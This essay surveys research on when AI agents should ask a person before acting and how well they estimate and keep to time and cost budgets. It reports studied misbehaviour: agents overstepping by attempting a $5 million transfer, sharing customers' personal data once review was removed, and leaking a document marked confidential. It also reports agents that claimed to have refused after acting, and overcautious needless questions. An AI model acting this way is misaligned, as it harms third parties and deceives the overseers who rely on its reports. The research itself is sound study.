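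When several agents work for one person, one agent's question can delay answers to the others, so an agent that looks only at its own task can't calculate the full cost of asking. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these delays reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The policy was given each search's probability of success, which a real agent would have to estimate. The simulated person also always answered correctly, and a real agent couldn't rely on that.

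### Does a larger harm make agents more careful?

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on how much an error would cost as well as how likely it is. If asking a person costs $5, an agent that is 98% sure should send a $100 order without asking. With the same confidence, it should ask before sending a $10,000 order, because the expected loss is $200. The user has less reason to worry about the loss when it falls on someone else.

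Later steps in a run can make an error more harmful. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an early action that can't be undone limits which corrections are possible later. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents canceled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the user with no flight. They could have searched for seats before canceling with almost no extra effort.

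Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on both versions in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly did 81% of the tasks they should have done, but refused or asked in only 59% of the cases where they should have.

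Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required writing a report. If they treated harm as a cost, they should have held back more reliably when the task involved a change, so this is evidence against a general caution about acting. A change isn't always harmful or permanent, though, so agents could still be more careful with the most dangerous actions. Three models clearly weren't, since they tried to make a $5 million bank transfer that failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

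Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, varied the harm more directly. They took 157 recorded agent runs with unintended risks, changed one feature of the situation at a time, and had 20 models choose the next action. A panel of three language models judged whether each action was safe. The table gives the average share of unsafe actions in cases where the agent had no safe way to do what the user requested, so it should have asked, refused or proposed something else.

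| Feature that the researchers changed | Part of the decision it affects | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect | Chance that a mistake does harm | 60% |
| How many people or things the action touches | Size of the harm | 57% |
| How vulnerable those affected are | Who bears the harm | 41% |
| How harmful the action's direct result is | Size of the harm | 38% |

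These figures suggest that models respond more to the kind of harm than to how many people it affects. The comparison is rough because each change fit only some of the recorded runs, so the rows cover different situations.

The result for review is the most troubling. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, so an error that would cost $100 has an expected cost of $10. If asking a question costs $5, the agent should act when its confidence is above 0.5. Without the reviewer, that threshold rises to 0.95, so the agent should ask much more often. But in 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely with a review in place, it acted unsafely after the researchers removed the review. For changes in scale, this happened in 14 of 78 cases. Both counts include only changes from safe to unsafe, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

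In one of these cases, models had held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company, but they shared it after the user approved this in advance and became unavailable. An agent that considered only the effects on the user could have a reason to share the data, since the user had agreed and was now harder to ask. But the harm would fall on the customers, who had not agreed.

### Does recognizing a risk change what an agent does?

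An agent may take a dangerous action because it doesn't recognize the danger, or it may recognize the danger and act anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tried to distinguish these two cases using 328 risky situations. When given a short abstract description of an action, such as deleting files without checking whether they matter, the models called it risky over 98% of the time. When they read the full record of a run containing the action, they recognized the risk 60% to 88% of the time. When they had to choose the next action themselves, they acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

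These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The last figure exaggerates the problem because the researchers built the situations from runs in which agents had already done something risky. The recognition tests were biased the other way, since every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have passed.

Newer models show a smaller gap between recognizing a risk and acting safely. Shang and colleagues found that strong models generally acted more safely when they had identified the risk in their reasoning. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which still acted unsafely about half the time after describing what could go wrong. Neither result proves that recognizing the risk caused the safer actions, because the most obvious dangers may be the easiest both to recognize and to avoid.

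Liu and colleagues studied tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the run. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning in a tool's output before it went ahead. Receiving a warning doesn't show that the agent understood it, but in some runs the agent clearly did. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label that marked a document as confidential and then reproduced the protected contents. In 115 runs, about 2.6% of those in which agents should have held back, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had refused.

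Prompting an agent to consider risk changes its actions. Tang and colleagues found that adding safety instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe actions from 18% to 55%. The rate was 80% when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action. An agent that did nothing would also score well on this measure, so the gain may have come with a loss of useful work. Still, the gain suggests that the model had knowledge about risk that it didn't use while working on the task.

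### Questions and interruptions in practice

Benchmarks contain far more traps than ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used its agents between late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

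New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching the work and interrupting when something went wrong.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were these:

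| Why Claude Code stopped | Why people interrupted it |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results (21%) | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To request passwords or access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
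| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Only the requests for approval seem to be mainly a response to risk. An agent that lacks a password has to ask for it, regardless of how it weighs acting against asking. When people interrupt to supply context or corrections, in some cases the agent probably should have asked and didn't.

Anthropic warns that Claude's higher rate of questions on complex tasks doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. A log records the questions an agent asks, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that its decisions to go ahead without asking are invisible. It is therefore much easier to count the questions an agent asked from usage data than the ones it should have asked.

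Of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible. If that is right, an agent could ask a person before every irreversible action without asking very often. But sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and few users would want to approve every email.

### Do agents ask about the right things?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for information they need. They removed three to five details from each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent couldn't find or guess these details, and most of the gaps became apparent only after it had started work. It could ask a simulated person, who answered if the question concerned one of the missing details.

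Four models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best results were about 39% on database tasks and 9% on software tasks. The test is strict because the agent has to find every gap. An agent that found each of four gaps 60% of the time would find all four in only 13% of attempts.

The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 61%. Just over half of each model's questions were relevant. On software tasks, Opus's questions covered 35% of the gaps, and only 26% of them were relevant. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task's aims, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This resembles the earlier finding that agents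 keep using a search tool after judging its results useless.

The simulated person answered immediately, so waiting time can't explain why the agents asked so little. They may not have noticed most of the gaps. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, they gave it 0.3 points for a relevant question and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Based on these points alone, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model learned to find more gaps and ask fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model probably learned something general about when to ask.

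### Why agents ask needless questions

An agent sometimes asks a needless question because it underestimates its chance of being right about what the user wants, even though the request or the project's files already contain the answer. For example, it may ask which test program to use when the project has only one.

An agent may also ask because it overestimates the work, even when it is almost sure what the user wants. Suppose a question costs $5 and a misunderstanding would waste only the agent's own work. If the work really costs $5, a mistake is no more expensive than a question, and the agent should do the job without asking. But if the agent estimates that the work will take 40 hours and cost $4,000, the confidence it needs to proceed without asking is 1 − 5 ÷ 4,000, or almost 99.9%. It would ask even if it were 99% sure.

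Inflated time estimates could cause such questions, as with the agent described earlier that asked whether to begin a phase of "one or two weeks". No study has counted how often this happens. Anthropic's categories don't distinguish doubt about the aim from worry about the amount of work, and HiL-Bench has no questions about whether to start a long job.

Agents may ask questions because they are unsure what the user wants or because they overestimate the work. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some agents a clearer request and others an accurate statement of how long the job will take, then checking which change reduces the number of questions. This matters to users because clearer instructions won't help an agent that already understands the request.

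### The case for asking anyway

A question can be useful even if the agent understands the request but misjudges how much work it involves. When an agent stops to say that the next phase will take two weeks, the estimate may be nonsense, but the person still gets to see the plan. They may notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, or realize that they no longer want the feature. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the related point that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what users intend.

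The threshold rule leaves this benefit out, because it counts only the mistakes the agent knows it might make. To include it, let m be the chance that a pause leads the person to correct the aim in a way the agent didn't foresee, and V the value of that correction. Asking is then worthwhile when

A < (1 − p) × E + m × V

Suppose an agent is 98% confident in an action, an error would cost $100, and asking a person costs $5. Asking saves $2 in expected errors, which doesn't cover its cost. If the pause also has a 5% chance of preventing $100 of misdirected work, the total expected benefit is $7, and the agent should ask. Overconfident agents benefit most from pauses at fixed points, such as a review of the plan, because they may never doubt themselves enough to ask.

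The same argument could justify almost any number of questions if m stayed constant, but m probably falls as questions become more frequent. Someone who has just approved a plan is unlikely to find a new mistake in it a minute later, and may stop reading carefully. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, which it says adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Users who watch the work can also correct the agent's aim without waiting for a question, as experienced Claude Code users seem to do.

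Pausing to ask a person is most valuable when nobody is watching the agent, especially early in a job, before it has done much work toward the wrong goal, or just before an action it can't undo. If the user is asleep, the agent can leave its question and continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

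## What makes an agent's cost estimates more accurate?

Agents that overestimate their working time probably base their estimates on how long a person would take. The easiest remedy is to ask for the estimate in a unit that people don't use for their own work, such as tool calls or tokens. Developers can also show an agent what it has used so far, keep a record of past runs, or train the model to stay within a budget. Researchers have run controlled tests mainly on training and on showing agents the time or budget they have left.

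### Changing the unit

*Agent Work Estimation Skill*, by ZhangHanDong, is a set of instructions of this kind that users can install for a coding agent. The agent must split the task into parts and estimate each one in rounds, without starting from a human developer's schedule. In each round, it writes some code, runs it, checks the result and fixes it. A routine part takes one or two rounds, and a part with poor documentation takes five to ten. The agent multiplies each figure by a risk factor between 1 and 2, adds 10% to 20% of the unadjusted total for joining the parts, and converts the result to minutes only at the end.

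Suppose a task has a routine part of 2 rounds with no added risk, a moderate part of 4 rounds with a risk factor of 1.3, and an unfamiliar part of 8 rounds with a risk factor of 1.5. Multiplying each part's rounds by its risk factor gives 2 + 5.2 + 12 = 19.2 rounds. Adding 15% of the original 14 rounds brings the total to 21.3 rounds, or about 64 minutes at the default of three minutes per round. This total includes both the agent's running time and the user's time spent reviewing.

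The instructions come with test cases but no results, and no controlled test seems to have compared forecasts in rounds with forecasts in minutes for the same runs. Changing the unit can also introduce a new error, as when Bai and colleagues asked agents to forecast token use and the forecasts were too low instead of too high.

Another option is to have the agent keep estimating in human time and give it a conversion, for example that a job that takes a person a week takes the agent ten minutes. A fixed conversion can correct an average overestimate, but it can't help an agent tell long jobs from short ones. If an agent expects every program to take 90 minutes, dividing by three only changes that to 30 minutes for all of them. In the October tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were three times too long on average, with a typical error of a factor of 3.8. If the errors are normally distributed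 on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would still leave a typical error of a factor of about 2.6.

Fixed conversions also go out of date. Dividing by three would have worked for Fable 5 in the earlier tests, but it would have made Fable 5.1's October forecasts too short by a factor of about 2.3. Even with the same model, new tasks can change the right factor. Sol's average overestimate fell from about sevenfold to threefold between the two tests, so dividing by seven would have made its October forecasts too short by a factor of 2.3.

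The time per step also depends on the set-up. In the TokenCast tests, GPT-5.4 typically made a call every six or seven seconds. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code through an outside provider, a typical step took 25 seconds. A conversion therefore needs checking whenever the model, harness, provider, effort setting or type of work changes.

### Telling an agent how much time has passed

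An agent with a clock can report almost exactly how long a finished run took, but it may still not use the time when it decides what to do. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user later asks about it again. A stock price may need another lookup after a few minutes, while a published regulation probably doesn't. A needless lookup wastes time and tokens, and skipping a necessary one can produce a wrong answer.

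The conversations covered 76 scenarios, each with shorter and longer gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. Random guessing would score 50%.

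The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models made more tool calls once they had timestamps, including when people preferred a direct answer. The timestamps therefore only slightly improved their judgment of when to check again. The Qwen3 models rarely considered the times, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts quoted a timestamp.

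Reminding models in general terms that time had passed made almost no difference. Example rules about when to repeat a lookup helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models. The largest gains came from training small open models on pairs of preferred and rejected actions, and these gains also appeared on scenarios left out of the training. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may use timestamps better.

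*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared limits in minutes with limits in turns. Two copies of a model had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words per minute. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when every message came with the number of seconds left.

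With a limit of five to nine messages instead, the same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time. Five messages were enough in 99% of negotiations, so the agents could clearly reach a deal in a short exchange. Yet agents given only an initial deadline in seconds exchanged 6.7 messages on average and usually failed. The comparison isn't exact, because agents with a message limit don't have to work out how much time a longer message would take.

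Repeated reminders to act urgently, which contained no numbers, led to even more deals than the countdown did. An agent can therefore behave better near a deadline without estimating the time left more accurately. In a later test, Sehgal and colleagues told some agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table shows how often each model reached a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Seconds left shown every turn | Agent told to track the time itself |
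|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Time tracking worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1 but slightly reduced GPT-5-mini's success. None of these methods was best for all three models, so a developer would have to test them on the model they use.

### Showing the remaining budget

Agents can also stop too early because they don't track how much of their budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed web-search agents, after every tool response, how many tool calls they had used and how many remained. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions.

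Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, one of these sets, show where the gain came from. The budget limits how many times the agent can call each of two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10, no display | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Budget of 100, no display | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
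| Budget of 10, with display | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the display, agents with a budget of 100 used only about 14 searches. Agents with the display and a budget of 10 did about as well for 31% less money, though they spent more than agents with the same budget and no display. Each additional correct answer cost about 64 cents when adding the display and about $2 when raising the budget to 100. The display also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels and told the agent to make the best use of its resources, so these instructions may account for some of the improvement.

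A limit on tool calls doesn't control how long a run takes if some tools are slow. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a run's duration into the time the model spends generating text and the time it spends waiting for tools. An agent with ten minutes can make at most 12 calls to a tool that takes 50 seconds, so it should plan each call carefully. If the tool is instant, the agent has time to try things quickly. In one text-based game with instant responses, a model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in the same time because it could take more turns. When each response took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games. An agent that doesn't know how slow its tools are can therefore choose the wrong approach even if it counts its calls correctly.

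Developers now offer both advisory budgets and enforced limits. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a countdown of tokens. Anthropic recommends them when a task has a predictable cost limit and the agent should finish in an orderly way, for example by summarizing its findings. In June 2026, task budgets were in beta for Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Enforced limits on cost or working time don't make an agent's own cost estimate any better. The spending cap that Avilla describes pauses the session at a set cost. Docker's agent software enforces ceilings on both cost and the time the agents spend working. Docker's software keeps these counts only in memory, so restarting the server gives a resumed conversation a fresh allowance.

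### Keeping a record of past runs

A log of past runs can correct an agent's forecasts of both time and token use, even though the two err in opposite directions. Much of the data is easy to collect. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, for example, every run ends with a message that gives its token use and cost. A harness would only need to save these figures with the running time and the agent's original forecast.

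Suppose a project's log contains five jobs:

| Job | Forecast time | Actual time | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a settings page | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| Fix a date error | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 50,000 | 0.3 million |
| Export data to a file | 90 minutes | 15 minutes | 200,000 | 2.4 million |
| Update a library | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 100,000 | 0.5 million |
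| Rewrite the login system | 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 400,000 | 4 million |

The median job took a quarter of the forecast time and eight times the forecast tokens. If the agent predicts 120 minutes and 300,000 tokens for a new job, the corrected forecasts are 30 minutes and 2.4 million tokens.

The log also shows how uncertain these figures are. In the five past jobs, the actual time was between 0.17 and 0.4 times the forecast, which gives a range of 20 to 48 minutes for the new job. If the new job is similar to the old ones, a range based on the lowest and highest of five ratios has only a two in three chance of containing the actual time, compared with 90% for a range based on 19.

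The correction works only if the agent makes each forecast the same way. If it reads the log first and shortens its own estimate, multiplying by a quarter would correct the error twice. The log should also include failed and abandoned runs, because these can be among the longest. After a change of model or harness, recent runs are a better guide than old ones.

No study seems to have compared an agent that can see a log of its own past forecasts and costs with one that can't, but there is some evidence for using records. With records of only 20 tasks of a new type, TokenCast predicted the remaining tokens better than the agents did. But the agents' own forecasts before a software repair were better than the median of earlier runs, so a log shouldn't replace the agent's judgment.

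### Training an agent to keep to a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested training most extensively, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to write short programs that operate simulated apps. The prompt stated a limit on steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and the agent saw how much of it remained at every turn.

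Seeing its budget wasn't enough for the model to work within it reliably. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks within a 36-step limit, and when given token limits, it exceeded them in more than half of its runs. Ordinary training for task success helped, but the better budget-based rewards improved both the success rate within the limit and the share of runs that stayed within it.

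Agents trained with three of these rewards also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with ten steps available compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only for task success made about one call per step whatever the limit.

One simple reward gave 1 for a success within the budget and 0 for everything else. A harsher version gave −1 whenever the agent exceeded the budget. Suppose an agent near its limit could make one more attempt, with a 30% chance of succeeding within the budget and a 40% chance of exceeding it. The attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 under the simple version, so the agent should make it, but 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 under the harsher one, so the agent should give up.

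The results fit this reasoning. The harsher reward generally produced the fewest overruns, but its success rate within the budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points for the simple reward. Ending each training run at the limit was worse still, at 7.6 points below. When a run can continue past the limit without earning a reward, the model can learn from the extra steps which actions to avoid.

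The improvement largely carried over to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks without further training. In BAGEN, by contrast, models trained to predict their remaining tokens did poorly on new kinds of task. An agent with a display may do better because it can adjust as its budget runs down, without knowing in advance how much of it the task will use. The new tasks also let the agent act through Python code, as in training, which may have helped.

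Training with limits in seconds has had mixed results. Ma and colleagues gave models three-quarters of the time they had originally needed for competition mathematics problems. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of the problems on time, compared with 30% for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. The trained model checked the timer on every problem, and the ordinary one on about half. But checking alone wasn't enough, since DeepSeek-V3.2 also checked every time and finished only 33% on time.

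The reward also gave correct answers a bonus for using more of the available time. This bonus could encourage an agent to check its work, but it could also teach the agent to wait. If two agents give the same correct answer within the limit, the slower one gets a higher reward.

Singh's *Interoception*, a student project for a Stanford course, reports a negative result. Singh trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with a simulated clock and time limits of 1 to 40 seconds. Before training, the model took longer to answer when the limit was longer (a correlation of 0.79), but it solved only 15% of the puzzles. Training it only to answer correctly raised accuracy to 55% but removed the correlation, and the model left 42% of the puzzles unanswered.

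Singh designed six rewards or training schedules and reported calibration results for five. None produced both good pacing and high accuracy. With a bonus of 0.15 for answering on time, the model solved 50% of the puzzles but ignored the limit. With a bonus of 0.3, it followed the limit closely but solved only 17%. These results come from one small model on one type of puzzle, with a single training run for most settings.

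All of Singh's completed designs gave some reward for a correct answer after the deadline. In the original design, an answer at twice the limit earned half the reward, so taking that long was worthwhile if it more than doubled the chance of being right. Lamb and colleagues' simple reward gave nothing for late success, which may be why it worked better, although the tasks and models also differed.

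Training can also teach an agent to consider what else it could do with its time, without a separate time limit for each task. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains an agent to maximize reward per unit of time. The agent uses its past attempts to predict its reward per unit of time, so a slow script must have a higher expected reward than a fast one to be worth running. On 22 machine-learning tasks, agents trained this way found good solutions sooner than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one case, the training led the agent to choose a simple statistical model over one with 1,200 decision trees.

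### When a visible budget makes an agent stop early

The main objection to showing an agent its budget is that the agent may behave worse when it sees it. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown from Fable 5 in very long sessions, and Cognition had success with a context window that appeared larger than it was. Both examples suggest that an agent can do better when it is less aware of the limit.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that their agents searched more when they saw the budget. Both results make sense if agents respond to how much seems to be left. An agent has a reason to continue when it sees 86 unused searches, and to finish when it sees a nearly full context window. The same countdown could therefore help early in a run and do harm later.

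If the harness enforces a limit that the agent can't see, the agent may start a large change just before the run ends and leave neither working code nor a summary. Showing the limit lets the agent finish in an orderly way, but the agent may start wrapping up too soon. One compromise is to show what the run has used and what similar jobs usually use, and to announce the limit only when the agent needs to start its summary.

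Developers can test this by enforcing the same limit with and without the display and comparing the quality of the work and the amount of unused budget. Nabi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small repairs and found that stating the limit gave no advantage over a neutral sentence. The result could differ on longer tasks, where an agent has more freedom to change its plan.

### Measuring forecasts, tracking and control separately

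A method that improves one ability may not improve the others. Astra, for example, was the best of three agents at keeping to a requested time, but not at forecasting how long it would take. Another agent learned through training to apply the escalation threshold almost perfectly, but did not learn to judge its own accuracy. An evaluation therefore needs separate tests for forecasting a cost, tracking it and keeping to a budget.

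| Ability | Test | What to report | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Ask before the work and measure the cost in a separate run | Average error, typical error, and whether longer jobs get longer forecasts | A stock guess that happens to match the average job |
| Tracking | Ask during or after a run how much it has used | Error with and without a clock or token count | An agent that reads the answer from a log |
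| Keeping to a budget | State a limit and let the agent overrun it | Share of runs within the limit, and share that succeed within it | An agent that gives up at once, or waits for the time to pass |

Lamb and colleagues report both how often an agent stays within its budget and how often it completes the task. An agent that quit every task immediately would stay within budget 100% of the time and complete nothing. If the harness ended every run at the limit, the test couldn't show whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

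The evaluation also has to specify whether the budget is a maximum or an amount the user wants the agent to use. On the longest requests in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable 5.1 typically stopped after about 30% of the requested time. That is a failure if the user wanted an hour of work, but it may save time if the user meant an hour at most.

Even when an agent finishes on time, evaluators have to check what it was doing. Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end of only 11 of 49 on-time runs on tasks that required tools. In 24 others it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in the remaining 14 it was sleeping.

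For nearly two-thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the shortest requested time as at the longest, which was typically 16 times as long. The score rose with more time on about a quarter of tasks, sometimes by a lot. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

These tests are expensive to repeat. The study cost about $93,000, and each agent did each task only once at each requested time, so the results for a single task depend a good deal on chance. A project's own log can provide many more forecasts and outcomes for very little money, but developers would still need some controlled runs to see how the agent behaves under limits that haven't been tried.
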